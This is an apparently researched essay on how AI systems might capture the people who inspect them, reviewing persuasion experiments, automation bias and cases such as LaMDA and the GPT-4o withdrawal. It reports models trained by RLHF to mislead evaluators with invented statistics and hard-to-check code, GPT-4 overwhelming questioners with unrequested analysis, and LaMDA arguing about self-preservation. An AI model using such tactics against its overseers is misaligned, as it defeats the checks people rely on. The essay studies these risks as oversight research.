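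If arguments do remain tied to facts, an inspector who admits her limits can still cope. With χ at 0.1, she would accept arguments between about 0.473 and 0.5 and do as well as a strong regulator. Nobody could grade real arguments that finely, but she could get the same result by asking for ten separate arguments from the wider range of 0.232 to 0.5, all of which she can follow. She would have ten times as much to read, and the model doesn't include her reading time. She would also have to tell the system, and whoever employs her, that she can't follow arguments above 0.5.

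## How persuasive are AI systems, and what makes them so?

In the model of capture by sophistication, an AI system has an advantage because it can produce arguments very easily. Researchers have tested how well such arguments persuade people, mostly by having AI systems discuss politics with members of the public.

To measure a persuasive effect, researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a persuader argue for a side fixed in advance, and then ask people to rate the statement again. A control group has a conversation about something unrelated, or no conversation. If the first group's average rating rises from 40 to 53 and the control group's rises from 40 to 41, the persuasive effect is 12 percentage points (pp).

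### Early results

For several years, AI systems seemed about as persuasive as people. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 experiments on AI communicators of all kinds and found no overall difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) looked only at large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, the models were more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

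The results behind that average vary a lot between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so they cover older models, and in seven of the twelve comparisons people read a single message instead of having a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for several features of the studies at once, the models did better in conversations. But they were estimating six numbers from twelve results, and they warn against relying on this finding.

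In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate topics such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They debated online against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had those details, it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

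The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the experiment does not show whether the details helped.

Salvi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. This feature of the design looks more important in light of later work.

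### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study so far, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in which 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people's views by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more.

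Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 pp. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 pp. The difference came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model once it has learned to predict text. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, but a developer can evidently make a model much more persuasive without making it bigger.

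Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive by training a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first model drafted at least twelve replies, and the second chose the one to send, much as the bank does with its urn in the sophistication model. This method added 2.3 pp for freely available models but only about 0.6 pp for commercial ones, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much. Choosing the best of many drafts therefore helps a persuader, but so far by less than the urn comparison might lead us to expect.

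A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from research on persuasion did worse than that simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values.

Personal details added only 0.43 pp on average, and never more than 1 pp, however the researchers used them. In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from tailoring GPT-4's political messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that other methods or better models might get more out of personal details. But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language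 Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's tailored messages on subjects such as exercise and charity were significantly more influential than untailored ones.

Tailoring an argument to the person probably helps a little, and perhaps more outside politics. But most of these experiments gave the model only a short profile or a paragraph about the person's opinion. An AI system that had worked with the same inspector for six months would have data on which objections she usually raises and which ones she drops, and nobody has tested how much more persuasive that would make it.

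The study estimates that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal details would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 percentage points, or about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 study did not compare the models with human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They worked at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments using six commercial models from four companies, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

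The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues. Participants messaged a partner for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. The researchers instructed the models to rely on information, because that had worked best before.

The researchers also tried to make the human competition strong. The first group of persuaders was a sample of ordinary people. The second had come through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 entrants. The third was 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues everyone would argue about, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The fourth group was 19 professional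 canvassers, who had had a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads compare each group with the AI's average across all three experiments, about 13 pp. The last uses only the AI conversations from the coached debaters' experiment. By that measure, the debaters were 6.0 pp behind the AI before coaching.

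Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 percentage point, which could be chance.

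Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately, since an average can obscure a few exceptionally persuasive people. The most persuasive human was a coached debater, whose effect of 9.9 percentage points was 4 points smaller than the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

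### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The debaters wrote replies of 54 words and took about a minute and a half over each. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers made the AI match the debaters' reply length and speed in some conversations.

Delaying a reply is easy, but the models were poor at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day. If E is the length they wanted on average, M the average so far and p the share of the conversations already finished, the new limit was

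(E − pM) ÷ (1 − p).

For example, if the target was 54 words and the first half of the conversations averaged 60, they would ask for 48 in the second half. The final average was 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

Under these limits the AI lost 4.2 percentage points and did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). The shorter messages didn't make people quit sooner, since these conversations lasted about as many turns as the others.

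This is good evidence that the AI's lead came from the amount it could write in the time, and it also helps explain the earlier draw between people and a GPT-4 that could write only a sentence or two. It is less clear whether the limit on length or the limit on speed was responsible, because the researchers imposed both together. The effect could have come from shorter messages containing fewer arguments, or from the delay giving the reader a minute and a half to think of an objection. Anyone who wanted to protect inspectors by limiting the length of an AI's messages would need to know which matters more.

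### Claims, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues favour an explanation based on claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The AI normally made about 37 such claims, but only about 12 when it had to write like a debater.

Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. With the limits in place, their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by about half as much, and they found the AI more human.

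The researchers then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 sets of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for it, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. The 2025 study had found the same pattern in its models, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

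The pattern is logarithmic, so going from 12 claims to 37 would increase persuasion about as much as going from 37 to 114. No one has tested whether the pattern continues that far. The builder's forty pages of software output would probably contain more than 114 claims, though the surveyor might have stopped absorbing them long before the end.

But 13 averages is a small sample, and the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, so persuaders who made more claims may also have been cleverer or better informed. The coached debaters also don't fit the pattern well. The reported increase implies that they made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. Perhaps they chose better claims or developed each one more fully. The number of claims probably explains much of the AI's lead over people, but something else also seems to make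 good human arguments persuasive.

It is also unclear why more claims should persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener cares about. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The difference matters for an overseer, because in the first two cases she is responding to the content of the arguments and in the third only to their number.

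The claims don't seem to need to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 study, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims (R² = 0.75). The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's sense of having learned a lot.

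In the 2025 study, automated fact-checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was more persuasive than the older one, but its accuracy rate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

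The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, the researchers told one model to use made-up information. It became no more persuasive, which suggests that being false does not itself make a claim more persuasive. But the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

A persuader can therefore mislead people without intending to. A model trained or instructed to be convincing will make more claims, more of them will be wrong, and the listener won't be able to tell which. An inspector in that position would base her verdict on how much the system had written and hardly at all on whether it was right. The surveyor who signs what she can't follow has the same defect. But the people here were judging policies, and nobody can say that changing one's mind about a policy is a mistake. Experiments on questions with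 known answers test the danger more directly.

### Does it change what people do?

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

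Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they usually ask for money out loud and here had to type. The experiment also had no slowed-down AI, so it can't show whether the AI's lead again came from how much it wrote. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because earlier work cited in the paper found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their attitudes.

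The participants' own impressions do not explain much either. They rated the AI above the canvassers on all fourteen questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them, including how much it had helped them plan to give. But giving away 60 pence may itself lead someone to think well of whoever asked for it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes earlier experiments on charitable giving in which changes to a chatbot's style affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it, but did not consistently affect how much they gave.

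### How long it lasts

In September 2026, the researchers followed up with the participants. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same statements again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how they used it.

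Earlier studies followed people for a shorter time and found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up with its 47 participants after about two weeks. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation with an AI tutor at first corrected students' misconceptions better than a textbook passage, but most of that advantage disappeared within two months.

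After ten months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'. Because some effect lasted, participants had probably not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. It is also some evidence that the AI did not persuade people by rushing them past their objections, since opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster.

This much decay is reassuring in politics, where an election may be months away, but an inspector usually decides soon after she hears the argument. If her doubts return months after she approves a system, it will have been in use all that time. She may also talk to the system every day during those months, and no one has yet measured whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

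### From survey participants to inspectors

Hackenburg and colleagues say a persuasive AI might mislead the people who audit AI systems, among others, but neither their study nor the other experiments described here tested any auditors. Nearly all the participants were people who take online surveys for money. They talked to strangers about questions they weren't responsible for, and they could lose at most £1.

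Some of these limits matter less for inspectors than for voters. In the preprint of their 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues write that perhaps the most important constraint on political persuasion is that few people will choose to sit through a long, fact-filled argument with a chatbot. An inspector has to read the argument as part of her job. The experiments also used only text, so they didn't test how the AI compares with a good speaker in person, but someone checking an AI system's work mostly receives text from it.

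Expertise should help an overseer resist persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 pp among those who knew more, a modest difference. But both groups were members of the public. A specialist checking work in her own field might be much harder to persuade, though we can't tell how much harder from these results.

Unlike the participants in the 2026 study, an inspector also knows whom she is dealing with. But knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to make little difference. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which a chatbot was about equally good at talking people out of conspiracy beliefs whether the researchers had introduced it as an AI or as a human expert.

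Warning people that an AI is biased against their side makes it less persuasive, but most of the effect remains. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans who held views on economics that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Before the conversation, some of them read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, and ChatGPT's persuasive effect on them was 28% smaller than on people who read no warning.

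In that experiment, ChatGPT defended the economists' view and had instructions to stay truthful. If the economists are right, the suspicious participants resisted a good argument.

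## Do people who check an AI's work get talked into errors?

An inspector's verdict that a beam will carry its load can be shown to be wrong, unlike an opinion about a policy. Several research teams have therefore tested AI arguments on questions with known answers, so that they can count the people who end up wrong after reading the arguments but would have been right without them.

A surveyor might pass a bad beam because she trusted the builder and never read his forty-page report, because she read it and believed a false explanation, or because it contained more than she could check in an afternoon. Telling her to read every page would help only if she hadn't been reading, and it could do harm if she had been misled by what she read.

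### A quiz with an adviser who may be lying

Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people online for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Most took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, with a reward for accuracy. Some took it alone. Others chatted as they went with either a human persuader, who earned money by getting them to choose a particular answer, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

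People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. They got 82% right when Claude argued for the correct answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had smaller effects in both directions, with accuracy at 78% and 62%. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, wrong advice cut accuracy from 75% to 58%.

A quiz-taker therefore gains about 12 percentage points from Claude when it is right and loses 15 when it is wrong. She breaks even if it is right a little over 55% of the time, and a system that was right nine times in ten would raise her score from 70% to about 80%. (This assumes she would treat a more reliable adviser the same way, though she might well trust it more.) For most purposes that is a good reason to listen. But someone whose job is to catch the system's mistakes is needed only when it is wrong, and in those cases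 she does worse than a person who never spoke to it.

### An adviser with a track record

Inspectors usually deal with the same system many times, so they might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with university students. Each student answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, about a question the student had been unsure of, it always disagreed with her.

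In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The model then persuaded 95% of the students who had seen it be right four times, and 61% of those who had seen it be wrong four times. About 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure at the start. In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure without learning the answers. The model persuaded 90% of the students it had advised well and 89% of those it had misled four times in a row.

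These students followed the model that was always wrong as readily as the one that was always right. They did notice some difference, because in a questionnaire afterwards they reported more mistakes from the model that was always wrong, 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale.

In a third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues made the last question much harder for the persuader. They chose a question the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had learned the answers along the way, 21% gave in to a model that had been wrong four times, and 67% gave in to one that had been right four times. Among students who never learned the answers, 48% gave in to the model that had been wrong and 38% to the one that had been right, a difference that could be chance.

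So feedback protects people from a bad adviser but can leave them more exposed to a good adviser's occasional errors. An inspector who has checked a system's work for a year and found it sound each time is in roughly the position of the students who gave in most often. Her trust is reasonable, but it makes her less likely to catch the first serious error. An inspector who never finds out which of her verdicts were right can't learn to distrust a system that keeps misleading her. This may be the more common situation, because a bank or a piece of software can take years to fail.

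Liu and colleagues' quiz-takers became harder to fool during the quiz. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question. The decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz-takers who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed its later advice 61% of the time, down from 73%.

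The difference may come from how much people knew. Liu and colleagues' quiz-takers could answer 70% of the questions by themselves, so they had a fair chance of noticing when Claude was wrong. Jones and colleagues' students averaged 49% in the first two experiments, no better than guessing. Even these students resisted false arguments better when they felt confident. In the first conversation, which was always about a question the student had felt confident about, the model won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions students were unsure about, being right gave the model no detectable advantage.

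### How much does the explanation matter?

To separate trust in the adviser from the effect of its arguments, Jones and colleagues gave some students a single line instead of a conversation. The line presented a wrong answer as correct and gave no reason. It led 17% of them to abandon a correct answer they had been very sure of. A conversation led 42% to do so, which suggests that trust alone explained some of the changes but the arguments explained more.

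In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues made a similar comparison with news headlines. 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing feedback from an AI system that was wrong about half the time. One group saw only the system's verdict, and the other also saw a reason generated by the language model GPT-3.

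In the researchers' preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a wrong verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and a false explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Belief in false headlines rose by 0.71 points with the verdict alone and by another 0.32 with the explanation. In both cases, about 70% of the effect came from the verdict. Bare trust therefore misled people more than argument did, the reverse of what happened in Jones and colleagues' experiment. The students in that experiment were defending answers they felt sure of, which may be why a one-line message persuaded so few of them.

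Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that false explanations, like fake news, may be more novel or more emotional. But false explanations may have had more room to change ratings, even if they were no more persuasive. A reader who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't raise her rating much when an honest explanation agrees with her, but she can lower it a lot when a false one disagrees.

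People were, however, less inclined to believe a false headline when the reason offered for it didn't support the verdict, whether or not the reason was true. A surveyor might similarly notice that "the steel came from an excellent supplier" doesn't answer a question about the beam's depth.

The form of an explanation may matter as well. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested an AI system whose explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how each one bore on the system's verdict. People who read these explanations relied on wrong advice no more than people who got no explanation. This is encouraging, although the paper warns that a system could mislead people by cherry-picking its evidence.

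### Models trained to win approval

The persuaders in Jones's and Liu's experiments argued for the wrong answer because researchers had told them to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a system can become misleading without anyone intending it, through a standard training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to maximize the predicted ratings. The developer wants correct answers, but this method rewards answers that people approve of.

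Wen and colleagues compared models before and after such training on two kinds of task. In the first, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the model's answer and its argument. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

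| Task and source of the approval signal | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong work that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public ratings of chatbots | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

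The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, so nearly all of the extra approval was a mistake. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance. Those checking programs put slightly more effort into the trained model's work, spending slightly longer on it (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

Before training, the models often defended wrong answers badly, for example by starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other. After training, their arguments were consistent and the evidence they invented was more plausible. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up and presented as a quotation. Quoted evidence therefore protects only evaluators who check that the quotations are real.

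The trained model's programs were also harder to read. In one case, the original model divided its code into small functions, which let the evaluator find the fault. The trained model's program for the same problem was written in tangled loops. It passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

That result is partly due to how the researchers set up the training. They had noticed that their evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones available. This trained the model to pass the kind of cursory check the evaluators made. The same thing could easily happen outside a laboratory, but the finding concerns weak checks and may not apply to thorough ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved at the tasks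 and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

The reading task has a similar limitation. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to skim or rely on the model's argument. Both models were also small, at about seven billion parameters, so it is hard to tell whether training a much stronger one this way would make it more convincing, more correct or both.

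### Does expertise protect?

Almost everyone in the experiments so far was an amateur at the task or a student of it. Most of the evidence about professionals comes from medicine, where researchers have long worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it.

The clearest comparison of experts with novices comes from an experiment that gave them suggestions without arguments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82%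 to 46% among very experienced ones.

Experience helped a good deal, since accuracy fell by 37 points among the experts and 60 among the novices. But the experts still got more than half of these mammograms wrong, although they could see the images and nobody had given them a reason to change their minds. They trusted the suggestions without reading the images themselves, and the ten correct suggestions at the start presumably encouraged this.

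*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

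The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores there by an average of about 28 points. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it, or whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than working without AI, because no group did so.

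*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI help. The review also reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an AI system's output is harder to verify. Inspectors are therefore likely to defer when they can't follow the AI's explanation, which is when deferring is most dangerous.

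In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model made less experienced physicians significantly more accurate but did not improve specialists' accuracy. The specialists may have already known the information in the lists, or they may have discounted it. If they discounted it, the habit that protects them from bad advice also keeps them from using good advice, much as the people who were warned about a chatbot's politics resisted its sound economics.

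Knowing about AI, a different kind of expertise, seems to give modest protection. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that wrong suggestions misled people with prior AI experience 32% of the time and people without it 40% of the time. The evidence on whether a thoughtful temperament helps is mixed. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking resisted best, but Danry and colleagues found no clear benefit from doing well on puzzles where hasty answers tend to be wrong.

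In Danry and colleagues' preprint, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe the headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Overconfidence could be the cause. But participants seem to have rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, and a fluent explanation can make anyone feel better informed.

These results fit together if the ability to check an answer is what protects people from being talked into errors. A very experienced radiologist can check a mammogram, up to a point, and a quiz-taker can check an answer against a fact she knows. A general reputation for competence doesn't help someone judge a claim she can't test. An eminent expert inspecting an advanced AI system may still be closer to the students in Jones and colleagues' study than to the radiologists, because there may be no expert who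 can tell by looking whether the hardest parts of the system's work are right.

### More than anyone can check

None of these studies tested professional inspectors who could question the system they were inspecting. The doctors read the chatbot's recommendations to help them diagnose patients, but they weren't responsible for deciding whether the chatbot was fit for use.

The nearest case is a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants by Kate Kellogg and colleagues, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. Many consultants questioned GPT-4's suggestions, and it generally responded by defending its original conclusion with more statistics. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered her and promised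 to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't asked for, which could overwhelm them.

Both accounts describe the model's tactics, but neither gives a figure for how often the consultants accepted something false. The education blogger Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer, and points out that the model dated from 2023. He also thinks GPT-4 was doing what people do when asked to justify an answer. A model that gives a consultant more support when asked for it isn't necessarily manipulating them. The study is good evidence that questioning a system can produce a great deal of extra argument, but it doesn't show that the extra argument misled anyone.

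Being overwhelmed by volume is the least well tested of the surveyor's possible failures. In the policy conversations, the number of claims correlated strongly with persuasion. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders, but after the researchers controlled for other features of the language, word count no longer clearly predicted whether people complied. Emphatic words such as "completely" and "totally" still did, though counting them is a crude way to measure confidence. The programs that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators were hard to read, which doesn't mean they were long, and the evaluators had responded by testing them more.

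None of these experiments gave two groups of people the same faulty work with explanations of different lengths, such as four pages and forty. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a surveyor who passes the beam after reading forty pages was worn down by the length or convinced by a particular argument.

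## Can an AI win over its overseers through identity, status or attachment?

A surveyor may trust a builder because he built her sister's house and she thinks well of him, even if he has neither worn her down nor convinced her by argument. Kwak attributed much of the bank supervisors' leniency to their relationships with bankers, the bankers' status and a feeling of being on the same side. An AI system can't build anyone a house or take an official to lunch, but at least one person whose job was to test such a system ended up speaking on its behalf.

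### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In the autumn of 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA, a chatbot the company was testing internally. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), his task was to find out whether its answers showed prejudice, for instance against certain religions. When he asked it about religion, it began to make statements about its rights and personhood, and he decided to press it on those. In another conversation it changed his mind about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells a robot to protect its own existence.

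Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, and he and a collaborator presented evidence of this to Google. He told the Washington Post that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Google put him on leave after he published transcripts of conversations with LaMDA, according to *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022). Google had fired him by the end of July 2022.

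Hardly any experts took Lemoine's side. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. The linguist Emily Bender said that people had built machines that "can mindlessly generate words" but hadn't learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Google answered that with so much data, an AI doesn't need to be sentient to feel real, according to the Post's summary, which is reproduced in Slashdot's *The Google Engineer Who Thinks the Company's AI Has Come to Life*.

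The common account of Lemoine as an inspector who changed sides is only partly right. His assignment was to look for prejudice, and Fortune (2022) reports that after his dismissal he still wanted people to know that LaMDA was prejudiced against some races and religions. His sympathy for the system apparently didn't stop him from reporting its prejudice. That sympathy would have mattered more if his next job had been to decide whether Google should shut LaMDA down.

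It is also hard to say how much of his change of mind came from a relationship. He had talked to LaMDA for months, but it had also given him arguments, and at least one of them had persuaded him. He was one engineer, so his case shows that this can happen to a tester, but not how often. Fortune reports that many others have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious, but gives no count.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

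There is more data about the public. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many people talked to in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. One user wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression (quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back. He said some users wanted a "yes man", but also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people depended on for their work (Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*).

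The reprieve lasted about six months. Early in 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some of those users planned street protests for 4, 6 and 11–12 February, including at the company's San Francisco headquarters.

Lai (2026) studied the earlier protest using 1,482 English-language posts from 381 X accounts over nine days. About 27% of the posts showed emotional attachment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Their writers had named the model, called it a friend or described its removal as a personal loss. About 13% mentioned depending on it for work. Lai concludes that forcing users to switch turned these private grievances into a collective protest. GPT-4o Restoration, a campaign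 site, counted a much larger set of posts and found that a "trusted relationship" was the most common reason for keeping the model, at 36%. The campaigners sorted those posts themselves, so the figure is best read as their account of their own motives.

All these percentages describe people who were already protesting. They don't measure how common attachment is among users, let alone among inspectors, who may like a system less because their job is to try to make it fail. OpenAI's 0.1% isn't a good measure of attachment either, because someone can be fond of an old model and still use the new one.

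Users attached to GPT-4o opposed its withdrawal, and in its press release the #keep4o campaign rejected the description of the model as "excessively flattering". They may well have been right about what it did for them. But their response is relevant to oversight because an inspector deciding whether the model flattered people too much would be weighing the same criticism, perhaps after months of being flattered.

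### Status

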